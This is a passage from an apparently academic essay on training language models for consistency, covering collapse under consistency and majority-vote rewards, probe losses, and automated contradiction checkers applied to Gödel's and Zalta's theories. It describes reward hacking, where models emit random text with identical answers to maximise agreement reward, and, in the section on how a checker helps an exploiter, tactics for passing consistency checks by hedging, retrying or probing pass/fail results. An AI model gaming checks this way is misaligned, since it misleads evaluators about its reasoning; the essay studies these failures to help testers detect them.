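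Dragonevskiy found two kinds of collapse. In one, the model gave every statement a credence of 0.5, much like the reference model that beat every real model on JevBench. In the other, its credences were extreme and consistent with each other, but no longer depended on the facts. Such a model might be 99% confident that Sydney is the capital of Australia and 1% confident that it isn't.

Pres and colleagues had suggested guarding against such outcomes by combining consistency training with ordinary objectives. These runs did this, since the model was still learning to answer factual questions, but half of them collapsed. The ordinary objective did not test whether the credences that the bettor traded on were accurate.

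In theory, consistency need not reduce accuracy. If we replace inconsistent credences with the nearest consistent ones, measured by squared distance, the Brier score always improves, whatever the truth is. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.9 in a claim and 0.9 in its negation. One of them is true, so the squared errors are 0.01 and 0.81, which add up to 0.82. The nearest consistent credences are 0.5 and 0.5, with a total squared error of 0.50. The correction works without any information about which claim is true, and in this example it leaves the model with no opinion.

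Dragonevskiy applied this correction to the original model's answers without any training. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% on claims and their negations but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% on pairs of paraphrases. Making two answers agree improves accuracy only if the better answer has more influence on the result.

### Adding an anchor

The second experiment added an accuracy anchor, a further penalty on the model of 0.5 × (p − t)² for every statement that the bettor could trade on and whose truth value was known. Here p is the model's credence, and t is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Statements about invented things had no anchor, because a credence of about 0.5 is appropriate for them. Dragonevskiy also lowered the weight of the bettor's profit from 1 to 0.3 and ran each of the two main conditions ten times.

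With the penalty and anchor, the guaranteed profit on claims and negations was 0.0015, compared with 0.282 in the runs trained only on facts, and the profit across formats was 0.041, compared with 0.116. Accuracy was slightly higher on facts (84.8% vs. 83.2%) and slightly lower on chains (91.4% vs. 94.0%). Eight of the ten runs met the criteria for stability, and one of the other two narrowly missed them.

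The lower weight doesn't explain the improvement, since four more runs with the original weight of 1 reached 95.1% on chains. Dragonevskiy also started testing the model on separate facts and bets every 200 steps, and kept the version with the best combination of accuracy and consistency. This could have prevented some collapses even without the anchor, but both this selection and the anchor relied on knowing the right answers.

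An ablation, which removes one component to see what it contributes, separated the effects of the anchor and the bettor. The anchor alone reduced the profit on negations from 0.282 to 0.118, and adding the bettor reduced it by a further factor of about 80. Across formats, the anchor alone did not reduce the profit, which was 0.137 with it and 0.116 without it. Training for consistency can therefore fix faults that training for accuracy does not.

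The effect also extended to some constraints that the bettor never used. Training on facts alone raised the average violation of transitivity from 0.0036 to 0.020, while training with the bettor and the anchor lowered it to 0.0015. In a replication with Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, accuracy on facts rose from 77.6% to 82.2%, and five of six runs were stable. When Dragonevskiy changed "it is not the case that" to "it is false that", a wording absent from training, the typical profit rose from almost zero to 0.005, still far below the 0.126 in runs without the bettor. The model had therefore learned more than a response to one phrase.

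Dragonevskiy also replaced the fixed bettor with a small neural network that divided its money among four real opportunities and four fake ones, without being told which were which. The network learned to put about 75% on the real ones, and the incoherence fell about as far as before. But accuracy on chains was only 73.5%, which Dragonevskiy attributes to the instability of training two networks against each other.

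### Confidence that looks like coherence

The method worked less well on the larger Qwen2.5-7B. The profit on negations fell from 0.118 to zero, but one of the four runs collapsed to 51.3% accuracy on facts and another narrowly missed the criteria for stability. Dragonevskiy then tried halving the weight of the bettor's profit and, separately, raising the weight of the anchor from 0.5 to 0.8. All four runs, two with each setting, were stable. Four runs are too few to settle much, but they suggest that a developer has to rebalance the two penalties for each model. The developer again needs questions with known answers to check whether the balance is right.

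Dragonevskiy had also measured the models before any training. The typical guaranteed profit within one format was 0.024 for the 1.5B model and almost zero for the 3B and 7B models, which seemed to show that larger models are more coherent. A later check measured the models' confidence as 1 − H(p)/H(0.5), where H(p) is the entropy of a credence p. This score is 0 for a credence of 0.5, about 0.53 for 0.9, and 1 for certainty. The 1.5B model typically scored between 0.3 and 0.7, and the 7B model scored close to 1 in almost every category.

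A model that is certain of everything automatically passes many consistency tests. If it answers "yes" with full confidence to A, to a paraphrase of A, and to "A and B", it violates no constraint on paraphrases or conjunctions. Only a question about the negation of A reveals the inconsistency. Dragonevskiy concludes that part of the apparent coherence at 7B was overconfidence. SmolLM3, an open model from Hugging Face, was much more confident about real things than about invented ones, as it should be. A tester can make this comparison without an answer key, because nobody has grounds for certainty about which of two invented people is older.

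Across formats, the 7B model was most inconsistent where its knowledge was weak. On bets involving negations and paraphrases, the typical profit was zero for capital cities and people's ages, but 0.43 for the heights of mountains and 0.48 for the lengths of rivers. Such inconsistency shows a tester which answers not to trust, so training that removes it without improving the model's knowledge makes those answers harder to identify.

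### Rewarding agreement with the majority

Researchers who train models on mathematics have run into the same problem with a simpler reward. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a 7B model answer each question 32 times and rewarded every answer that matched the most common one. They gave it no correct answers. The method relies on correct solutions all reaching the same result, while wrong answers tend to differ, so the most common answer is right more often than a single attempt.

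With two of the three sets of training problems, this training roughly doubled accuracy on new competition problems, matching what the model achieved when rewarded for correct answers. On the third and hardest set, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the reward rose sharply. The model had begun to write essentially random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this strategy maximizes the reward, because identical answers always match the majority.

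They found three remedies. A developer can stop training at the peak, using a small set of problems with known answers to identify it. The developer can also take the majority answers from a fixed copy of the original model instead of the one in training, or train the model only on the easiest third of the problems. Those can be selected without an answer key by choosing the problems on which the original model's answers agree most often.

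*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the collapse may have little to do with reasoning ability. One model trained on majority votes worked through a nested fraction correctly and calculated 109 + 33 = 142, but gave 0 as its final answer.

One method tried to prevent this collapse by comparing paraphrases. The model earned a reward if its answer to a problem matched the majority answer to a reworded version, and vice versa. Training was stable on one set of problems but still collapsed on another, since a model that answers 0 to everything also answers 0 to every paraphrase and so still earns the reward. A second method took the majority answers from a slowly changing copy of the model, and training stayed stable on both sets. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, in percent, after training on the harder set.

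| Source of reward | Grade-school problems (GSM8K) | Competition problems (AIME 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 26.2 | 4.6 |
| Majority vote | 64.1 | 9.2 |
| Agreement between paraphrases | 75.9 | 10.6 |
| Slowly changing copy | 91.9 | 14.3 |
| Correct answers | 85.1 | 20.6 |

The slowly changing copy works somewhat like faithfulness in the models of reflective equilibrium, because it makes the model's earlier judgements harder to abandon. This helps in mathematics, where the original model's most common answers were often right. On the competition problems, where those answers were right less often, rewarding correct answers still clearly worked better.

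### Too little exploration and too much

Another remedy is to reward exploration, meaning anything that keeps a model's answers spread out. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, analyze a single question with n possible answers. The reward for an answer is the probability that another sample agrees with it, and a term with weight c pulls the probabilities toward an even spread. There are three regimes:

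- If c is below 1/n, the model almost always collapses onto the answer that was most probable at the start.
- If c is above n/(4(n − 1)), the model ends up giving every answer the same probability.
- Between these values, the result depends on where the model started.

With ten possible answers, the leading answer ends up with more than 90% of the probability when c is below 0.1, and every answer gets exactly 10% when c is above 0.28. A developer who raises c far enough to rule out a confident error therefore makes the model completely uninformative.

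Hwang and Hwang also prove that exploration can't correct a wrong majority if it treats all answers alike. Such exploration never changes the order of the answers' probabilities, so a wrong answer that starts out more probable than the right one stays more probable.

In the main experiment, the model received a bonus for rare answers. If N of the G samples give the same answer, each of those N samples gets a bonus of −c log(N/G), on top of a reward of 1 if the answer matches the majority. If seven of eight samples agree, each of the seven gets 1 + 0.13c and the eighth gets 2.08c. The eighth gets more if c is above 1/log 7, or about 0.51, so a bonus of this size should stop the samples from becoming unanimous.

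They tested this on 128 mathematical problems, chosen so that the model's most common answer was initially wrong on half of them. Without the bonus, between 66% and 79% of the problems they tracked collapsed onto one answer. With c at 0.6, fewer than 2% did. With the bonus, at least one of 32 attempts was correct on 71.0% of the problems, compared with 56.1% without it, but a single attempt was correct only 36.5% of the time, compared with 48.1%.

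A right answer among the samples is useful only if something can pick it out. A separate model, trained to evaluate reasoning, chose among 32 attempts at each problem. It picked a right answer on 56.9% of problems when the attempts came from the model trained with the bonus, 52.6% when they came from the model trained without it, and 60.3% when they came from the model before any of this training.

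### Learning from its own inferences

A model can also become more consistent without any reward for consistency. Gregor Betz, who helped build the formal model of reflective equilibrium with principles and commitments, tried this with Kyle Richardson in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium* (2022). They first ask why language models contradict themselves. Suppose three authors rank people from tallest to shortest. The first has the order Ana, Ben, Cara, the second has Ben, Cara, Ana, and the third has Cara, Ana, Ben. Each author is consistent, but two of the three think Ana is taller than Ben, two think Ben is taller than Cara, and two think Cara is taller than Ana. A model that adopts the most common opinion on each question therefore contradicts itself.

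Dragonevskiy proves a related result about formats. Suppose half of all authors affirm a claim and half deny it, but those who affirm it write 80% of the texts in one style and 20% of those in another. A model that predicts text perfectly will have a credence of 0.8 in the claim when the question comes in the first style and 0.2 when it comes in the second. More data of the same kind won't remove this difference, because it is part of what the model has to predict.

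Betz and Richardson simulated 120 groups of authors who wrote about the order of 200 objects in an artificial language, and trained a small model on each group's texts. Some of the models violated as many as one in five transitivity constraints. DebateLab@KIT's *Can Large Language Models Rationally Revise Their Beliefs?* summarizes a method for reducing these violations, in which a model writes down its beliefs and what follows from them, then trains on what it wrote. In one set of groups, this reduced the share of violated constraints from about 15% to less than 4%. More training on the simulated authors' texts brought no comparable improvement.

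Betz and Richardson also checked whether the models had avoided contradiction by becoming vague. They measured informativeness as the average of (1 − 2x)², where x is a credence, so a credence of 0.5 scores 0 and certainty scores 1. Most models began overconfident, and in these informativeness fell sharply and then gradually rose, in some cases above the level of the authors' combined opinions. The models sometimes wrote down consequences they had disbelieved and then came to believe them. Betz and Richardson found in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (2023) that similar training gradually brought a model's credences into line with the laws of probability.

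So training can make a model more consistent without making it vague. It is less clear whether the models became more accurate, because the simulated authors disagreed about an order that had no correct version. A model that comes to believe what its opinions imply is like a utilitarian who accepts that the surgeon should kill the patient, and its new beliefs are only as good as the opinions it started with.

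### A loss that any feature satisfies

The difference between vacuity and confident error was already visible in a method from 2022. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to find out what a model knows even when it writes something false. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations and estimates the probability that a statement is true. Instead of correct answers, they used the loss

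[p(A) − (1 − p(not A))]² + min{p(A), p(not A)}².

The first part is a consistency loss, which is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. Burns and colleagues noticed that a probe could bring this loss to zero by always outputting 0.5, so they added the second part, a confidence term that is zero only if one of the probabilities is zero. For comparison, the table also includes an accuracy anchor, which is the squared error of both credences when A is true.

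| Credence in A | Credence in "not A" | Consistency loss | Confidence term | Accuracy anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |

The confidence term rules out vacuity, but it can't distinguish the last two rows, so a probe that gets every question wrong has a perfect loss. Burns and colleagues acknowledged that their loss doesn't determine which of the probe's two groups of statements is true. They suggested that conjunctions could in principle settle this without an answer key, since joining a true statement to a false one with "and" always produces a false statement. In their tests, they used whichever labeling was more accurate, and the probe was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers.

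The confidence term also penalizes honest uncertainty. Suppose 70% of the claims of some kind are true, and the model can't tell which. The confidence term is lowest if the model reports certainty about all of them. The anchor's average is lowest, at 0.42, if the model gives each claim a probability of 0.7, and rises to 0.60 if it reports certainty that they are all true.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the problem extends far beyond reversed answers. A probe has a loss of exactly zero if it answers "yes" with certainty for one group of questions and "no" with certainty for the rest, and any property can define the groups, such as whether a question has an even number of words. The consistent ratings that depend only on whether an argument contains an example score well on Oesterheld's measure in the same way.

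The proof shows only that such solutions exist, so Farquhar and colleagues tested whether training finds them. They asked a 70B model whether movie reviews were positive and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probes then did no better than chance at identifying positive reviews, but many identified the added word perfectly. When the prompt instead mentioned what someone called Alice thought of the review, the probes learned to identify Alice's opinion. Farquhar and colleagues expect that it will also be difficult for future methods to distinguish a model's knowledge from the beliefs of a character it is simulating. On philosophical questions, a probe might identify what a typical utilitarian would say, which is consistent and confident whether or not utilitarianism is true.

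### From facts to philosophy

None of these researchers trained a model on philosophical questions. Oesterheld came closest by selecting prompts, and found only weak links between consistency and good judgement. The training experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters and mostly covered simple facts or mathematical problems with short answers.

The mechanism behind the collapses should carry over to philosophy, because it depends on the reward rather than the subject. A model that always gives the same answer gets the maximum reward for agreement on any question, and a credence of 0.5 in every claim and its negation is as consistent in ethics as in geography. The early gains are less likely to carry over. Majority voting helps in mathematics because wrong answers tend to differ from one another, but in ethics people often make the same mistakes. If we had trained a model on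 the English texts of 1785, its most common answer would probably have been that sex between men deserves punishment. Rewarding agreement would have made that answer unanimous and given Bentham's opposing view no chance of prevailing.

Developers also have fewer claims they can use as anchors. In the surgeon case, a developer can fix the credence in the medical facts at 1, since the example stipulates them. The credences in the principle and in the wrongness of the killing can then add up to at most 1. Suppose the model starts at 0.90 for the principle and 0.95 for the verdict that the killing is wrong. A penalty on the excess over 1 pushes both down equally, and if they fall at the same rate, they end at 0.475 and 0.525, which leaves the model with almost no opinion about either.

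Adding a reward for credences near 0 or 1 would raise the larger credence and lower the smaller one until the model was certain that the killing is wrong. Most people share that conclusion, but the model would reach it only because it was slightly more confident in that claim at the start. If the two starting credences were swapped, the same training would make it certain that the surgeon should kill the patient. The anchor on the medical facts doesn't affect which conclusion the model reaches.

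An anchor on facts might still help indirectly, if a model that learned to be well calibrated about rivers and capitals also became more careful about ethics. Dragonevskiy's results don't show whether this happens, since the test statements came from the same templates as the training statements. Expert ratings of arguments, like those in LMCA, would be a closer anchor. They would penalize a model that relied on a superficial feature, but they would constrain its conclusions only if it based them on its ratings of the arguments. A developer would have to test separately whether it does.

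## Whether automated checking makes the exploit easier

Developers can also pursue consistency without any training, by letting a finished model run a checker on its own views. The loop has four steps:

1. The model states its view as a list of claims.
2. A program searches the list for claims that can't all be true.
3. If the program finds a conflict, the model edits the list.
4. The program checks the new list, and the cycle repeats until no conflict turns up.

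Philosophers have always revised their views in response to objections. But a program may find a conflict in seconds, where a colleague may take weeks, and it can run again after every edit.

### Minimal conflicts and minimal corrections

Computer scientists use two kinds of set to describe a contradiction. A minimal unsatisfiable subset, or minimal conflict, is a group of claims that can't all be true but would be consistent if we removed any one of them. A minimal correction set is a group of claims whose removal makes the rest consistent, though removing only part of the group would not. *Generalizing Redundancy in Propositional Logic* (2012) traces the connection between them to Raymond Reiter's research on diagnosing faults, where a correction set is a list of components that might be broken.

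The three surgeon claims are a minimal conflict, and each claim alone is a minimal correction set, meaning that dropping it makes the other two consistent. If the medical facts are fixed, the person can either give up the principle about saving the most lives or bite the bullet and give up the verdict that the killing is wrong.

Suppose the person also holds two claims about McCloskey's sheriff:

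4. Executing an innocent man would save hundreds of people, and nothing else would save as many.
5. Executing him is wrong.

There are now two minimal conflicts, one among claims 1, 2 and 3 and the other among claims 1, 4 and 5. A correction set must include at least one claim from each. If we treat both sets of facts as fixed, the person can withdraw either claim 1 alone or claims 3 and 5 together.

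A program set to remove the fewest claims would withdraw the principle. General principles are involved in more conflicts than single verdicts are, so this setting tends to leave people with unconnected verdicts. A program set to keep principles would remove both verdicts instead, which means biting both bullets. Neither setting depends on any argument about killing. Neither program could offer the more thoughtful repair, a principle about using people's bodies, because a correction set contains only claims to remove.

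*Tunable Online MUS/MSS Enumeration* (2016) describes MARCO, a standard algorithm for finding these sets. MARCO takes a selection of claims that it hasn't yet classified and checks whether they are consistent. If they conflict, it shrinks the selection to a minimal conflict. If they are consistent, it adds claims until any further addition would create a conflict, and the claims left out form a minimal correction set.

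Suppose MARCO starts with all five claims, which conflict. It removes claim 5, and the other four still conflict, so claim 5 stays out. The same happens with claim 4. Removing claim 3 leaves claims 1 and 2, which are consistent, so MARCO puts claim 3 back. It tests claims 2 and 1 in the same way and puts them back too. Claims 1, 2 and 3 remain, which form the surgeon conflict, and the algorithm then skips every selection that contains all three. If it next tries claims 1, 3, 4 and 5, it finds the sheriff conflict in the same way. When it tries claims 2, 3, 4 and 5, it finds them consistent. Adding claim 1, the only one left out, would bring the conflicts back, so claim 1 alone is a minimal correction set.

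An older algorithm, CAMUS, works in the opposite direction, first computing all the minimal correction sets and then deriving the conflicts from them. This works because, as *Efficiently Explaining CSPs with Unsatisfiable Subset Optimization* (2021) explains, the minimal conflicts are exactly the minimal sets that share at least one claim with every correction set.

### How a checker helps an exploiter

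A model can use a checker's report to identify which claims to weaken. Suppose a view has 50 claims, and the only minimal conflict consists of three of them. A model that withdraws one claim at random has a 6% chance of removing the conflict, but a model that knows which three claims conflict can always remove it by withdrawing one of them. It could instead add "other things being equal" to one of the three, which would keep the list at 50.

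Hiding the conflict from the model doesn't help much if it can retry. Even if the program reports only "pass" or "fail", the model can leave out each claim in turn and rerun the check. Within 48 checks, it will find a claim whose omission makes the rest pass.

Retrying also makes it easier to pass by luck. If each rewording of a view has a 5% chance of passing a test for reasons unrelated to its quality, a model that tries 60 rewordings has about a 95% chance of finding one that passes. That version would still have only a 5% chance of passing a new test of the same kind.

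A model may also learn the types of question in a test. For example, it can learn never to give "A and B" a higher probability than A, without learning anything about A. Dragonevskiy predicted that a model trained on constraints linking a certain number of claims would become consistent on new examples of that size, but not on larger ones. But training on pairs of claims also reduced violations of transitivity, which links three. This may mean the models learned something general about consistency. It also means a tester can't assume that secret types of question will reveal which models have only practiced for the test.

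### What a checker can miss

Programs can check small groups of claims quickly. Fifty claims contain 19,600 groups of three, and each group needs a short calculation. Dragonevskiy notes that for any fixed group size, the work grows only as a power of the number of claims. But checking whether all the credences together obey the laws of probability is NP-complete. Solutions to problems in this class are easy to verify, but no known method finds them quickly in every case.

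A program that checks only small groups of claims can miss contradictions in long chains. Suppose someone compares ten populations and is 95% confident that the first is better than the second, that the second is better than the third, and so on down to the tenth, and also that the tenth is better than the first. If "better than" is transitive, at most nine of these ten claims can be true, so the credences should add up to at most 9, but they add up to 9.5. Any nine of the claims could all be true, so a program that checks groups of up to nine would miss the inconsistency.

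NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and programs often solve large practical problems of this kind. A person can also point the program to a suspicious chain, so the difficulty matters more when nobody has suggested where to look.

### How a checker can hurt an exploiter

A tester who writes the questions controls which claims the model must judge. In ACCoRD, as Cooper and colleagues explain, the model gives only probabilities and rankings, so it cannot add "in some sense" or "other things being equal". It can still answer 0.5 to everything, but this is incoherent when a question has three or more exclusive options, because the probabilities add up to more than 1.

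A tester can also split one of the options to catch a model that divides its credence evenly among them. Suppose one instance is asked whether none, some or all other animals are conscious, and it gives each option 1/3. If another instance is given the same question with "some" split into three narrower options, it gives each of the five options 1/5, so "some" gets 3/5 in total. Neither instance has access to the other's question, so they can't coordinate on one list of options.

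More questions also make it harder to hide a bad repair. If each new question about a view's consequences has an independent 5% chance of exposing a conflict, 100 questions have a 99.4% chance of exposing at least one. A questioner can do better by choosing each question based on the previous answers, as in cross-examination, or by learning where a model is weak, as Dragonevskiy's trained bettor did.

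None of this catches someone who bites bullets consistently. But a checker can derive consequences that the person had not noticed, and others can then judge whether those consequences are acceptable. This happened with a famous argument for the existence of God.

### The contradiction in Gödel's argument

In 1970 the logician Kurt Gödel showed his colleague Dana Scott notes for an argument that God exists. The basic notion is a positive property, roughly one that a perfect being would have. A being is God-like if it has every positive property. Benzmüller, Weber and Woltzenlogel Paleo, in *Computer-Assisted Analysis of the Anderson-Hájek Ontological Controversy*, list the five axioms of Scott's version:

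1. Of any property and its negation, exactly one is positive.
2. If a positive property necessarily implies another property, that property is positive too.
3. Being God-like is positive.
4. Positive properties are necessarily positive.
5. Necessary existence is positive.

The first step is to show that, for each positive property, something could have it. A property that nothing could have would necessarily imply every property, including its own negation, because there could be no exceptions. If such a property were positive, its negation would also be positive by axiom 2, contradicting axiom 1. A God-like being is therefore possible.

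The next step uses essences, which are properties of a thing that necessarily imply all its properties. A thing has necessary existence if each of its essences must have an instance. A God-like being would have necessary existence, since necessary existence is a positive property, and being God-like would be one of its essences. So if there were a God-like being, there would necessarily be one. In the modal logic Gödel used, this and the possibility of a God-like being imply that one necessarily exists.

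In 2013 the theorem prover Leo-II found a contradiction in Gödel's own version of his ontological argument, which philosophers had discussed for decades. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo report in *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument* (2016) that they took a long time to understand and verify the prover's output. According to Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta in *Computer Science and Metaphysics* (2019), the decisive step was a guess in which Leo-II tried replacing a variable with the property of being different from oneself.

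Nothing could be different from itself, so the property of being different from itself necessarily implies every other property. Gödel's definition of essence did not require a thing to have its own essence, so this impossible property is an essence of everything. A thing has necessary existence only if all its essences have instances, and the impossible one cannot have any, so nothing could have necessary existence. But axiom 5 makes necessary existence positive, and every positive property must be one that something could have.

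If we keep Gödel's definitions, axioms 1, 2 and 5 are a minimal conflict, like the three claims about the surgeon, so any correction set must include at least one of them. Scott kept all three and changed the definition of an essence, adding that a thing must have any property that is its essence. Benzmüller and colleagues describe this as a cosmetic change, and Scott made it without knowing about the contradiction. The repair therefore came from an idea of what an essence is, decades before any program identified the conflict.

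Benzmüller and Scott (2025), in *Notes on Gödel's and Scott's variants of the ontological argument*, add that some of Gödel's earlier notes contain the missing requirement, so the omission may have been a slip. They also tested another repair, which keeps Gödel's definition of an essence but stipulates that an impossible property implies nothing. Nitpick, a program that searches for situations in which all the axioms are true, confirmed that the result was consistent. But one of the situations it found contained no God-like being, and the impossible property counted as positive there. Benzmüller and Scott had to add a more general axiom about combining positive properties to rule this out. Checking only for consistency would not have revealed the problem.

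### Who accepted the consequence

Scott's version is consistent, but it implies that every truth is necessary, which philosophers call modal collapse. Kovač, in *Modal Collapse in Gödel's Ontological Proof*, credits the proof of this collapse to J. H. Sobel, and automated provers later confirmed it. Suppose it is raining in Leeds. A God-like being then has the property of being such that it is raining in Leeds. Being God-like is an essence of that being, so being God-like necessarily implies this property. A God-like being necessarily exists, so it is necessarily raining in Leeds. The same reasoning applies to any truth, including truths about what people choose.

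C. Anthony Anderson avoided this by keeping only half of axiom 1, so that a property and its negation can't both be positive, but neither has to be. He then revised the definitions of "God-like" and "essence" to make the argument valid again. Kirchner and colleagues point out the drawback that there can be several God-like beings that differ only in properties that are neither positive nor negative. A review essay in Inference reports that most people who have considered the matter think Gödel's stronger axiom was a mistake, and argues that weakening it loses nothing of value.

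Melvin Fitting changed the sense of "positive" instead. In Scott's version, the word applies to properties that different individuals can have in different possible worlds. Fitting applied it to fixed sets of individuals. This avoids the collapse and leaves most of the argument unchanged, but it also means that if honesty is positive in Fitting's sense, an honest person could not have been dishonest. Kovač kept the axioms and restricted their scope, so that "being such that it is raining in Leeds" no longer counts as a property.

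These changes resemble withdrawing a claim, changing its sense and limiting its scope, but the people who proposed them explained them and worked out what followed. Petr Hájek and Frode Bjørdal proposed further versions. Benzmüller and colleagues checked Anderson's, Hájek's and Bjørdal's versions and found them all consistent and free of modal collapse, so these two tests gave no reason to prefer one. Further questions revealed differences, such as that in one of Hájek's versions it no longer followed that being God-like is positive.

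Gödel may have accepted the consequence. Benzmüller and Scott think he probably wanted it, and Mühlenbeck and Benzmüller (2026) attribute to him a view of the world "with modal collapse, but without limited determinism". If they are right, he wasn't biting a bullet, because he never found the consequence absurd. Either way, the provers could establish only that it follows from the axioms, and people had to decide whether to accept it.

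The most recent work identifies more precisely which axiom to weaken. Odifreddi and Gomes argued in 2026 that arguments like Gödel's cannot avoid modal collapse, in which every truth is necessary. Benzmüller proved otherwise in *Demodalising Gödel's God?* (2026), using Anthropic's Claude to help prepare the computer-checked proofs. He assumes that in each possible world, the positive properties satisfy axiom 1, any combination of two positive properties is positive, and any property shared by everything that has a given positive property is also positive. On these assumptions, modal collapse occurs exactly when axiom 4 holds.

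His counterexample has two worlds and one individual, who exists in both. In each world, the positive properties are those that the individual has there, so the individual is God-like in both. Suppose it is raining in only one of them. The property of being such that it is raining is then positive in that world but not in the other. This violates axiom 4, and the rain is not necessary.

Benzmüller also tested theories with far fewer axioms. One has a single axiom, which implies that a God-like being necessarily exists. The theory is consistent and avoids modal collapse. But Benzmüller points out that the axiom really only requires every world to contain a God-like being, so it in effect assumes the conclusion. A model that kept editing Gödel's theory until the programs reported a valid argument, no contradiction and no modal collapse could stop at this theory.

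The programs also could not settle whether the possibility of a God-like being still follows when Gödel's axiom about combining positive properties covers only two properties at a time. The provers found no proof, and Nitpick found no counterexample. Benzmüller explains that counterexamples exist but require infinitely many individuals or worlds, whereas Nitpick searches only finite cases. A user who took Nitpick's failure to find a counterexample as evidence that none existed would have been wrong.

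### A paradox in Zalta's theory

The philosopher Edward Zalta's theory of abstract objects, such as numbers and fictional characters, distinguishes two ways of having a property, encoding and exemplifying. Sherlock Holmes encodes being a detective, because the stories describe him as one, but he doesn't exemplify it, because no actual detective is Holmes. He does exemplify being a fictional character. The theory implies that, for any condition on properties, some abstract object encodes exactly the properties that meet it.

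Without restrictions, this leads to a paradox that philosophers already knew. Let K be the property of encoding some property that one does not exemplify. There should then be an object that encodes only K. If it exemplifies K, it must encode a property that it doesn't exemplify, and the only candidate is K. If it doesn't exemplify K, then it encodes a property that it doesn't exemplify, so it does exemplify K. Zalta had blocked the paradox by not allowing properties to be defined in terms of encoding.

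*Mechanizing Principia Logico-Metaphysica in Functional Type Theory* (Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta, 2017) describes how the paradox came back when Daniel Kirchner translated the theory into the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. The restriction did not cover phrases of the form "the object such that ...", so one could put the forbidden definition inside such a phrase. Kirchner could not verify a basic rule for these phrases, and when he assumed the rule anyway, he derived a contradiction.

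The repair lets anyone write a definition that mentions encoding, but the theory no longer assumes that every definition picks out a property. A definition picks out no property if it applies to one object and not to another even though the two necessarily exemplify all the same properties. This test is reasonable because a real property could not distinguish two such objects. The exceptions are not a hedge, because a reader can use the test to work out which definitions fail without waiting for the next paradox.

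Kirchner and colleagues report that the theory lost no important theorems in the revision. Further work with the program extended it. In the 2019 paper, they describe a more general version of its central theorem about possible worlds and a proof that there are at least 16 distinct properties, where Zalta had shown only six. Vacuity can't explain this success, because a vacuous repair would have removed theorems instead of adding them.

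### What decides between the two cases

A comparison like this is one of the best protections against easy repairs. A tester can list what a view implied before an edit and check how much still follows. In the surgeon case, someone who simply withdraws the principle loses its verdicts about rescue boats and scarce drugs. Someone who adopts the principle about using people's bodies keeps those verdicts, and so does someone who decides that the surgeon should kill. A tester can therefore use the comparison to detect vacuity and most hedging, but needs other grounds to choose between the last two views.

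The tester should also ask new questions after the final edit. If the model can revise its view and then face the same questions, checking mainly helps it pass. A superficial repair is more likely to fail when the new questions cover consequences the model could not anticipate. The tester can also limit the number of checks, since unlimited "pass" and "fail" reports eventually reveal the conflict to the model.

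For prose, much depends on whoever translates it into claims a program can check. Even Gödel's symbols left room for interpretation. His conversation with Scott did not settle whether "positive" applies to fixed sets of individuals, as in Fitting's version, or to properties whose instances can vary, and modal collapse follows on only one reading. An essay leaves many more choices to the translator. If the translator treats every "other things being equal" as an unlimited exception, it will find few contradictions, and a model could learn to use wording that the translator treats as harmless.

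Nobody seems to have measured whether automated checking makes philosophical prose better or just emptier. The work on Gödel and Zalta concerned theories already written in formal logic, and the philosophers who repaired them were not trying to raise a score. Their success is therefore weak evidence about what a model would do under pressure to pass such checks.

Researchers could test this by asking models to write essays defending a moral view and letting half of the models revise with a checker. Readers would then use each essay to predict the model's verdicts on new cases. If the revised essays contained fewer contradictions but led to worse predictions, the models had probably hedged. Experts could detect unearned bullet-biting by grading the reasons the models gave for each change, without knowing which essays had gone through the checker.
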